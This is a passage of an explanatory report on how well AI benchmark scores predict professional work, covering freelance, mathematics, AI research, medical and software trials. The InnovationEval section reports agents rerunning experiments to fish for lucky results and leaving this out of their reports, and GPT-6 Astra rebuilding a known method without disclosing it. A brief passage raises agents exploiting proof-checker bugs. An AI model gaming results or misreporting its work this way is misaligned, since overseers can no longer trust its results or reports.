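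Each project has a written brief, the files needed to do the work, and what the freelancer delivered. The freelancers reported that the projects took an average of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5 hours. The average price was $633.

Mazeika and colleagues first tried grading with detailed rubrics but found that work could meet the listed requirements and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. They instead asked trained evaluators to compare the AI's work with the freelancer's. To pass, the AI's work had to satisfy the brief at least as well as the freelancer's and be acceptable to a reasonable client. The best agent passed on six of the 240 projects (2.5%).

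Evaluators agreed with one another more than 94% of the time, which sounds very reliable. When nearly everything fails, though, high agreement is easy to get. If two evaluators each passed 2.5% of the projects at random, they would still agree about 95% of the time:

0.975² + 0.025² ≈ 0.95

The agreement figure is therefore weak evidence of whether the evaluators would pick out the same successes. It should become more informative as scores rise, because random grading would produce agreement of only about 73% at a pass rate of 16%.

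The comparison is also demanding in one respect, because the AI's work has to match that of a particular professional who finished the job and chose to offer it as a sample. Nobody has measured how often a second freelancer would pass the same test. Some competent people would surely deliver something worse, so the human pass rate is probably below 100%.

Investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers invented the 480 tasks in APEX-Agents, a benchmark from Mercor. Each task takes an expert about two hours. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes one in which the agent must decide whether the data exposed in a breach is personal data under European law. The agent has to find the relevant documents in a file system that also holds papers about an unrelated client and about privacy laws outside the EU. A language model then checks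 the agent's answer against a rubric of facts.

| | Epoch Automation Reports | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Regular work at Epoch AI | Mostly past freelance projects | Tasks invented by professionals |
| Number of tasks | 11 | 240 | 480 |
| Grader | Epoch AI staff | Trained human evaluators | A language model |
| Standard | Everything required of an employee | As good as the freelancer's work and acceptable to a client | A rubric of facts |
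| Best score in early 2026 | No model tested | 4% | 30% |

Early scores for how often AI could do professional work depended heavily on the test. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the top score on both the Remote Labor Index, with 4%, and APEX-Agents, with 30%. At that time, GPT-5.2 Pro equalled or beat professionals in 74% of comparisons on GDPval.

Differences between the tasks explain much of this spread. Remote Labor Index projects take people longer and mostly call for images, video or 3D models, which AI systems handle less well than text. About 90% of APEX-Agents tasks need only a written answer. However, Mercor's reviewers used language models to make the APEX-Agents tasks harder, and Brand and Burnham think it is unclear how much this made them differ from normal work. A low score on APEX-Agents could therefore reflect difficulties that bankers and lawyers seldom meet.

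### What an automatic check misses

Human grading is slow and expensive, so the Remote Labor Index team tried to automate it. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the team built an AI judge that opened the AI's work and the human's in real applications and decided whether a client would accept the AI's version. They adjusted the judge's strictness until it agreed with human evaluators on four earlier models, which had a combined pass rate of 3.3%.

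The judge then graded work from two newer models and passed two to three times as many projects as human evaluators did. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for the human evaluators, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. A firm that relied on the judge's pass rates would have overestimated its usable work by the same factor. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could help to track which ones are improving.

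For example, one client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. To notice these flaws, a judge has to open and inspect the 3D file, which requires the skill with professional software that AI agents lack.

Automatic checks should be most reliable in software, where a program can run the code to test whether it works. The evaluation group METR had maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, review AI-written code that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of it.

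A maintainer has to check that the code works, but also consider whether it fits the rest of the project and who will look after it in a year. If maintainers would reject half of the passing solutions, they would accept only about 35% of the attempts by a system that scores 70% on the benchmark.

The AI agents in METR's study date from 2024 and 2025. They couldn't revise their code in response to comments, as human contributors usually do before a maintainer accepts a change. Some of the rejected code may have needed only small corrections. The study is good evidence that passing the tests isn't enough for acceptance, but weaker evidence about how often an agent would succeed if it could revise its work.

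Brand and Burnham think an AI judge is a reasonable choice for APEX-Agents because the rubrics consist of fairly objective facts that don't depend on one another. A model can check whether a memo gives the right sum much more easily than whether a chair looks well designed. However, the Remote Labor Index judge had also looked accurate on the models used to set it up, so it would be wise to compare any AI judge with human graders again whenever a new generation of models appears.

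### How much work do these tests cover?

Even a perfect grader can judge only the work included in the test. Mazeika and colleagues started with all 64 of Upwork's job categories. They excluded jobs that require physical work, such as local photography, and jobs whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. They also excluded projects that required dealing with people and work that evaluators couldn't easily inspect in a web browser, including some kinds of programming. This left 43 categories, and the final set covers 23.

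The 240 projects cover about a third of the categories on one freelance marketplace, which itself excludes most nursing, teaching and building work. They add up to more than 6,000 hours, roughly what one person works in three years. Earlier benchmarks were even narrower. According to Mazeika and colleagues, they concentrated on software, web research and writing, which make up a much smaller share of real freelance work.

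Some researchers think broad coverage is the wrong aim. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) chose 11 fields in which they expect advanced AI to be most valuable, including chip design, cybersecurity, biology and law, and deliberately left out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scored 12% when they released the benchmark in early November.

In a later article, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise GDPval and another broad test of agents, Agents' Last Exam, for choosing fields by their share of GDP or from O*NET, the US government's catalogue of occupations and their tasks. They argue that AI's economic effects are concentrated in a few fields and that many ordinary tasks aren't worth the price of the best models.

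Choosing tasks this way makes sense for an investor who wants to know where AI companies will earn money, but it is a poor way to measure how much of the economy's work AI could do. A claims handler at an insurance company, for example, would learn almost nothing from the result about whether AI could do their job. A 12% score on unusually hard work doesn't mean that AI would fail 88% of ordinary office tasks.

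Benchmark coverage matters more if AI improves unevenly. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) distinguish between "crashing waves", where ability rises suddenly on a small set of tasks, and "rising tides", where it improves gradually across many. They are studying which pattern AI follows, using workers' evaluations of AI on more than 3,000 tasks from across the labour market. If progress comes mostly in waves, rapid improvement in the few fields that benchmarks cover would be little evidence of improvement in other fields.

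A test also has to give a job a clear beginning and end. Brand and Burnham point out that in GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index, the AI receives one set of instructions, works alone and hands in one result. At work, people ask what the client wants, show a draft, and change direction if the client dislikes it. They also have to remember the company's policies and what a colleague is doing on a related project. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index supply only the files needed, so the worker doesn't have to decide what is relevant.

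For this reason, Brand and Burnham argue that even very high scores wouldn't show that AI could take over these professions. They expect people to spend less time carrying out tasks and more time planning them, handing them to AI and checking the results, as many programmers already do. However, they expect progress on the benchmarks to go along with real usefulness.

Passing a benchmark would be better evidence that an AI system can do freelance work than that it can do most other jobs. A freelancer who receives a brief and some files and sends back a finished animation is doing something close to what the Remote Labor Index tests. If an AI system could pass on nearly all such projects, many clients would have little reason to hire the freelancer. It would be much harder to draw the same conclusion about a lawyer or a consultant, whose clients often don't know at the start what they need.

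### How quickly are the scores rising?

Within a year of the first results, the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% (6 of 240 projects) to 15.8% (38 projects). Claude Fable 5 achieved the newer score. With 240 projects, chance could plausibly shift that score by about five percentage points in either direction, which is too little to explain the rise.

Better test conditions explain some of it. In the original tests, the agents had one hour for each project and little of the software they needed. The Center for AI Safety now gives them up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a graphics processor when a task needs one. A second AI agent also plays a demanding client, criticising each draft until it approves one or the money runs out.

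The models have improved as well. Fable 5 passed almost twice as many projects as Opus 4.8 in the same scaffold. Its budget was $150 per project, compared with $50 for Opus 4.8, but the Center for AI Safety raised the limit because Fable 5 costs more to run. According to Brand and Burnham, the top score was still only about 4% after an earlier improvement to the time limits and software, so better conditions don't help much if the model can't use them.

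An AI system that scores 15.8% isn't yet a bargain. If every attempt used the full $150, each acceptable project would cost about $950, compared with an average of $633 for a freelancer. Many attempts cost less than the limit, so the actual cost is lower, but that doesn't include the time someone would spend looking through about six projects to find the acceptable one. The Center for AI Safety judged that a client would reject all three of the Fable 5 projects it chose as illustrations. One was a 3D model of an engagement ring, which was much better than earlier attempts but had crude, rounded prongs holding the stone.

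AI success rates didn't fall on projects that had taken people longer. Models could finish in minutes some digital art or programming that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music or test a fast-moving video game, which a skilled person can do fairly quickly. A manager therefore can't assume that AI will be able to do a department's short tasks before the long ones.

AI systems are also getting better at using ordinary software, which was one of the main weaknesses in Ho's trial and in the AI judge. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities useful for AI research are also improving rapidly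 and becoming harder to measure.

In February, Ho estimated when AI would do each of his three tasks well enough for him to use the result. He gave a 50% chance of success by late 2027 for the interactive website, by mid-2028 for publishing an article, and by around the end of 2028 for writing one. Hong and colleagues expect people to hand tasks to AI one at a time as its output becomes good enough, as happened with the basic chart.

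Ho doesn't expect to lose his job as soon as AI can do all three tasks, because he would move on to whatever AI still did badly. Epoch AI's staff, for instance, write questions before podcast interviews. If Claude became better at that, they would still have to listen to the guest and think of a good follow-up question.

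## Where has success on tests carried over to expert achievement?

Mathematics is the best case for trusting benchmark scores. Within about a year, AI systems went from solving an eighth of the hardest problems on one benchmark to proving the most famous open conjecture in the field. This is evidence against the view that benchmarks mainly measure skill at benchmarks.

### From FrontierMath to the Riemann hypothesis

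FrontierMath's hardest problems are in Tier 4. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 problems, or 13%. GPT-5.4 Pro later scored 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. After Epoch AI fixed the benchmark's faulty problems, Claude Fable 5 scored 88%, and OpenAI reports 98% for GPT-6 Astra.

The repairs explain only a small part of this rise. Epoch AI corrected or removed 19 of the tier's original 50 problems. Even if the earlier models had been marked wrong on all 19, GPT-5 Pro would have solved only about 20% of the sound problems, and GPT-5.4 Pro about 60%.

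Leaked answers are an unlikely explanation too. OpenAI funded the benchmark and so has 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions. But GPT-5.4 Pro solved seven of those 28 and 11 of the 20 that Epoch AI withheld. A leak would produce the opposite pattern, though with so few problems the difference could be chance. Fable 5 was made by Anthropic, which has no such access.

GPT-5.4 Pro also solved a problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint. The shortcut makes the problem a worse test, but a mathematician who found such a paper would have done good research.

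All of these problems had known answers. The more important evidence comes from questions that nobody had been able to settle. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, describes this as the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem. In September OpenAI solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. It released hundreds more results in October. (Williams counts 706, while a Quanta Magazine report gave 377.)

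In August, Howlett reported in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that Claude had made significant progress on a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis but couldn't prove the hypothesis. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof made with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns where a certain function equals zero. Mathematicians use those locations to estimate how often prime numbers occur.

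The result on the Riemann hypothesis is much harder to dismiss than the earlier ones, which a sceptic could put down to AI solving whichever famous problems happened to be easy for it. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI safety advocate Eliezer Yudkowsky, who points out that people had named this problem in advance, over three decades, as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI.

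Few people had inferred from the benchmark scores that a proof was close. According to Yudkowsky, forecasters still expected one in 2035 a week before the announcement, and Williams reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated about 2050. Claude put the chance of a proof within a 40-day window at 0.05%. People underestimated AI in this case, the opposite of what sceptics usually worry benchmark scores will lead them to do, and they couldn't have learned otherwise from a saturated benchmark.

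### What people contributed

Alpöge's statement, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, is the best account of who did what on the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge decided to combine two quite different ideas from a simplified version of the problem, then found the right setting for trying them on the real problem. Alpöge writes that from there Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

One of Alpöge's examples concerns how the new argument adapts an older proof of a similar statement about functions. The older proof relies on multiplicity, the number of times a function is zero at the same point, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Claude proposed imitating multiplicity with a long chain of theta lifts, a standard way of carrying certain highly symmetric functions from one setting to another, and suggested that a sum of length X would need a chain of length √X. Alpöge expected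 this one-line suggestion to astonish other mathematicians. If his account is right, Claude supplied some of the central ideas as well as the labour.

This account is still one person's recollection, and that person works for the company that makes Claude. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding it. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises an earlier Quanta article that contrasts Alpöge's months of repeated work with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt.

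The Riemann proof, the most famous result, shows what an expert mathematician and Claude can do together, so it isn't the best evidence about what AI can do alone. The October results are better evidence that the tested ability carries over, because a single prompt followed by a single answer is much closer to how a benchmark tests a model. OpenAI's staff presumably chose the problems, but outsiders can't tell exactly how much else they did, because the company names no individual authors on these papers.

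The models also relied on earlier human work. The mathematician Tim Gowers, quoted in Quanta Magazine, observed that OpenAI's model used "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans" to disprove the unit distance conjecture, but he thought that no human should get credit for the solution. Every mathematician builds on other people's theorems, so relying on earlier work doesn't count against the model.

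### Why the step is short in mathematics

FrontierMath problems and open conjectures are both stated precisely, so the system starts with the whole question, which a lawyer's or designer's client seldom provides. The main differences are that FrontierMath problems have known solutions and the benchmark grades only the final answer, whereas an open conjecture requires a proof.

The result is also unusually easy to check. Alpöge wrote no ordinary paper and instead released 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of a mathematical argument. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof after four checks:

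1. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean.
2. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors and got the same proof file.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem at the end of the code is exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted every step.

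Only the check on the formal statement depends on human judgement, and that check covers a short definition rather than 17 million lines of argument. The proof-checking software could also be faulty, which became a more serious worry in 2026. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and that some people wondered whether an agent might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner hadn't seen any agent try this without being asked. He built one of the checkers used on the Riemann proof, and that checker comes with a mathematical proof that it can't accept a false proof.

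Reliable checking matters because it makes failed attempts nearly harmless. Suppose that a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each independent try. In 300 tries, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. But someone has to find the good attempt among the bad ones. If p is the chance that an attempt is right and f is the chance that the checker accepts a wrong one, and the checker always accepts a right one, then:

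share of accepted attempts that are right = p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose a model makes 300 attempts at a proof, and 1% of them are correct. If a checker wrongly accepts one bad proof in a million, 99.99% of the proofs it accepts will be correct. If it wrongly accepts 5% of bad proofs, as a tired human reader might, it will accept about 15 wrong proofs along with the three correct ones, so only 17% will be correct. A model that fails 99 times in 100 can therefore be an excellent assistant to a mathematician with a reliable checker, but useless for writing legal memos, which are harder to check, even though its success rate is the same in both jobs.

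### What a proof leaves out

None of these results shows that an AI system can choose a question worth answering. People posed the Riemann hypothesis and the unit distance conjecture long before language models existed, and generations of mathematicians worked out why they mattered. FrontierMath doesn't test this ability either, because it supplies the questions.

Experts also have to explain their results. According to Torres, written versions of Alpöge's argument ran to more than 250,000 pages. His short sketch of it makes no sense to experts in the field, Quanta Magazine reports, and one of them said the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously. In a March interview that Williams cites, Tao said mathematicians prize problems like this partly because they expect a solution to require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two areas. The proof may well contain one,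 but somebody still has to find it, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects to take years.

David Holmes, a mathematician who helped write a declaration on AI and authorship, told Quanta Magazine that people have traditionally expected an author to have the idea, write the text, take responsibility for it, be embarrassed by a mistake and answer further questions. Holmes thinks a language model can't meet all of these expectations. A new preprint server, Hexagon, asks contributors to disclose how much of a submitted text they understand.

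These gaps limit the claim that AI can do a mathematician's whole job, but they barely diminish the achievement. A person who proved the Riemann hypothesis would be among the most celebrated mathematicians alive, even if they explained things terribly and had never posed an interesting question.

### A research problem with a noisy score

AI research might be the next place to look for the same success, because it is technical, much of it produces a numerical result, and the leading companies say they are building automated AI researchers. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, Epoch AI's test of whether an agent can carry out an AI research project from start to finish.

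Epoch AI asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a technique for improving a language model after its initial training. The agents had to think of ideas, write the code, run experiments, interpret the results and decide when to stop. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time, a strong existing method to beat and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their results with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method from a recent paper by human researchers that neither model had seen. In SDPO, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

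The comparison uses the share of SDPO's improvement that the agent's method achieved:

share of gain = (agent's score − baseline score) / (SDPO's score − baseline score)

Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the existing method, on a generous reading. If the existing method scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, for example, Sol's method would have scored 53.5. But Sol's method made training much slower, and when Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of time, its share of the gain fell to 15%. Even this seems to have come from copying techniques that Sol already knew. Fable 5's method produced no improvement.

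The agents' reports suggested otherwise. When they struggled to make progress, both agents reran nearly identical training runs, which can make a useless method look better by luck. The best result from ten runs of a useless method will, on average, be about 1.5 standard deviations above the method's true score. Fable 5 described its reruns in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its report, and Sol didn't mention its reruns in its report.

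A thousand noisy experiments will almost certainly produce an impressive number by chance, whereas failed attempts to prove a false theorem don't make it look true. InnovationEval therefore doesn't fit a simple division between work that a computer can mark and work that it can't. A computer could mark the task, but each attempt was expensive and the marks were unreliable unless someone checked how the agent had got them.

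The models evidently had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as thinking of one. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which came out while Epoch AI was finishing the study, both showed signs of having memorised the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, which it didn't disclose in its report. Fable 5.1 started to build SDPO but stopped after several disappointing experiments. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of the three matched the original result.

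The study compares the agents' work with only one paper, and SDPO is a demanding comparison because published methods are mostly the ones that worked. Many human researchers would also fail to match it with 3,000 hours of GPU time. The result is good evidence that these agents couldn't be trusted with a whole research project, but it doesn't show that they did worse than a typical researcher would have.

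### Is the gap growing?

The contrast between the Riemann proof and InnovationEval raises the question of whether AI is improving faster on verifiable tasks, where a program can check the result, than on open-ended ones. If it is, success in mathematics is a poor guide to how soon AI will succeed at other work. AI's effects on society also depend on how quickly people and organisations change. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) consider advanced AI a transformative technology, but they expect the pace of this change to limit its effects more than the pace of progress in capabilities.

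There is good evidence of a gap between success on tests and expert achievement. METR measures models' time horizons, or the length of task they can complete. On its original tasks, this length had been doubling every four months. In November, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Models Lag on Judgment-Heavy Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

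Whether the gap is growing depends on how one measures it. Over roughly the same year, the best score on FrontierMath's Tier 4 rose from 13% to 98%, and the best score on the freelance projects of the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 15.8%. The difference between them grew from about 10 percentage points to about 82. But the mathematics score multiplied by 7.5 and the freelance score by 6.3, which is much the same rate. The mathematics score also has almost no room left to rise, so on these two tests the difference in points will shrink if freelance scores keep improving. (Freelance projects are an imperfect stand-in for open-ended work, since AI often fails them because it can't use the software.)

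Todd (2026) argues in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress* that people confuse being worse at something with not improving at it, and that AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check. Todd thinks verifiability is a matter of degree, so the usual training methods still work where feedback is slow, but take longer. Todd also thinks skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to others, but allows that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at anything with a definite test, including improving AI.

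InnovationEval is evidence against the fastest version of that forecast, because the agents failed even though there was a definite test. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) also suggests that being checkable isn't enough for rapid progress. It compared rates of public discovery up to August 2026 and found that people were finding software vulnerabilities much faster than before and mathematical results somewhat faster. It found no dramatic acceleration in optimizations, even though a better solution is often easy to verify. The comparison came before the autumn's mathematical results, and it can't include discoveries that AI companies keep to themselves.

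Results look more promising for single AI research tasks than for whole projects. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants to use either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the Opus group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot, and the participants supplied the judgement that the agents in InnovationEval lacked. Newsroom America also mentions a heavily redacted METR study which found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic.

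Data from inside other companies are less impressive. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates of the length of task that models can complete 80% of the time with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own work. The benchmark-based estimates are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. At OpenAI's ratio, a model with a benchmark-based estimate of 33 hours would manage real research tasks of about one hour. The exact ratios depend on Naam's method of converting index scores into task lengths, but a modest error in the method wouldn't explain a gap that large.

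Owen and Bye plan to expand InnovationEval and run it again. The new results would be much easier to interpret if some human researchers got the same 3,000 hours of GPU time, because nobody knows how often a good researcher would have come up with something like SDPO.

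## Do scores predict results when people use the system?

The agents in InnovationEval worked alone, as systems do in most benchmarks. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, counted 231 benchmarks that 11 leading developers highlighted when they announced new models in 2025. The few in wide use, such as GPQA Diamond and AIME 2025, give the system a written problem and grade its answer.

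Doctors and lawyers work for other people, and many of them now work with AI. A system's score alone doesn't determine the result of this work, which also depends on what the user tells the system, whether the user can judge its answer, and how the work around it is organised.

### A trial of medical advice to the public

In a 2026 poll cited in *CARE-Bench* (2026), 32% of US adults said they had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether such chatbots help people decide what to do. (Bean also led the review of 445 benchmarks.)

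Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and revised them until they agreed on which of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, was best for each. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that could explain each scenario.

The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website. Participants worked through up to two scenarios each, giving 600 responses per group. They had to choose a course of action and name the conditions they had considered. The conditions counted as correct if at least one matched the doctors' list.

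When given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If a third of the chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group would have.

The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time, but people using them did so no more than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

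The first comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average and a model that lists several has more chances of a match. The choice of care also matters more to a patient than the name of the condition, and the gap on that choice was about 12 points. Even so, the chatbots did not measurably help people identify conditions or choose care.

### What people tell the system

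Much of the loss happened before the users had to judge any advice:

| Model | Named a relevant condition alone | Mentioned one in conversation | Chose the right care alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Command R+ scored lowest at naming conditions on its own and highest in conversation, although the differences in conversation are small enough to be due to chance.

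Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out important information, and in only seven of those did the user mention more symptoms later. In one example, two people described the headache scenario to the model in similar words. One got advice to lie down in a dark room, and the other got advice to seek emergency care. Only one of them had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, but Bean and colleagues treat the different advice as inconsistency in the model.

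*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. For 66 of them, the diagnosis that doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's history matched their final diagnosis. A benchmark that supplies a complete history therefore leaves out a large part of the doctor's job, which is asking the patient for that information.

Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, used the trial's data to divide the 61-point drop into steps. Accuracy fell from 95% to 83% when patients' own messages replaced the doctors' text, and to 64% when the exchange became a conversation. It fell the remaining 30 points between the conversation and the user's final answer. The size of each step depends partly on the order of the steps. The drop in the conversation step is surprising,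 since the model can ask for missing information in a conversation.

Better benchmarks could capture roughly the first half of that drop. One way to try to capture the rest is to have a second language model play the patient, which Bean and colleagues did in 300 conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. The models mentioned a relevant condition to real users at close to the same rate, so the main thing the simulation missed may be people's tendency to overlook good advice.

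The simulated results also failed to predict which scenarios would go badly. If they had predicted the human results perfectly, a line fitted to the two sets of scores would have had a slope of 1. The slopes were all zero or slightly negative for naming conditions, and between 0.20 and 0.33 for choosing care. These estimates are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios per model, but they are clearly well below 1.

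Exam questions were no better at predicting how people would do when using the models. Bean and colleagues took 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario. These results are a good reason to wait for MAI-DxO's planned study with real patients.

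### Would newer models help people more?

The trial ran from August to October 2024, so its models are now far behind the best ones. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but consider it unclear whether people using those models would also do better. Later evidence only partly resolves this.

Some of the evidence concerns newer models working alone. In *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) gave 45 cases to 22 ChatGPT models, ten times each. The best model, o1-mini, chose the right level of care 74% of the time, and newer models were no better overall. *CARE-Bench* cites a study in which ChatGPT Health recommended too little care in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home.

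Those failures may come partly from the test. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) found that more natural messages raised accuracy by 6.4 points in one experiment, and that forcing the model to answer with a letter from A to D caused some of the errors. A second experiment didn't support the conclusion that natural conversation fixes the problem.

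In the most encouraging trial, *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, researchers randomly assigned 68 students to work with or without a language model. Students with a model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the others. In one case, a rare disease of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with a model got it right and none of the others did. The trial shows that a gap as large as Oxford's isn't inevitable, but it isn't evidence that untrained patients would benefit as much, because medical students know which symptoms to mention and what the answer means.

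Doctors supervised every chat when Google tried a chatbot with real patients, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). No chat met the safety criteria for being stopped, but the doctors stepped in to correct or supplement up to six. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the chatbot improved anyone's care.

Researchers still need to repeat the Oxford trial with current models and untrained users. This would be cheap by the standards of medical research, since Bean and colleagues paid participants £2.25 each.

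### Can the user judge the answer?

The models in the Oxford trial suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of those suggestions were correct. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7% were correct, so users were only slightly better at picking out the correct suggestions than if they had chosen at random. The models contributed to this by giving users mostly incorrect suggestions to choose from.

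Specialists are better at this, but they can be misled too. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 dermatology doctors with CORA, which looks up medical sources and cites them in its answers. The doctors answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Over 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

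Doctors were more likely to accept CORA's answer when they thought a citation supported it, which helped when CORA was right and did harm when it was wrong. Doctors who had started with a wrong answer switched to CORA's correct one 76.9% of the time if they thought a source supported it, and 34% of the time if they didn't. When CORA was wrong, doctors who had started with the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases where the citations looked unconvincing, but in only 8 of 23 where a citation seemed to support the error.

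Those last figures come from just 48 decisions. The doctors' impressions also weren't assigned at random, so the questions where a wrong answer looked well supported may have been harder. Still, a firm that plans to have experts check an AI system's work shouldn't assume that citations will make the experts catch its mistakes.

### When help takes longer than the work

Someone who can explain a task to an AI system and judge its answer may still gain nothing from using it, because explaining and judging take time. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) report a trial they ran for METR with 16 software developers. The developers supplied 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, from projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid the use of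 AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The trial measured the change in the time a task took:

change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

Tasks took the developers 19% longer with AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts' predictions were even further off, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine-learning researchers 38%.

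Screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, and checking the output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. The projects averaged over a million lines of code and had strict standards, many of them unwritten. Becker and colleagues say their results don't rule out large savings on small new projects or unfamiliar code, so a model that slows down one team could still help another.

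These results are now mainly of historical interest. One participant warned in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that anyone still citing them three months later would be making a mistake.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, report the results:

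| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
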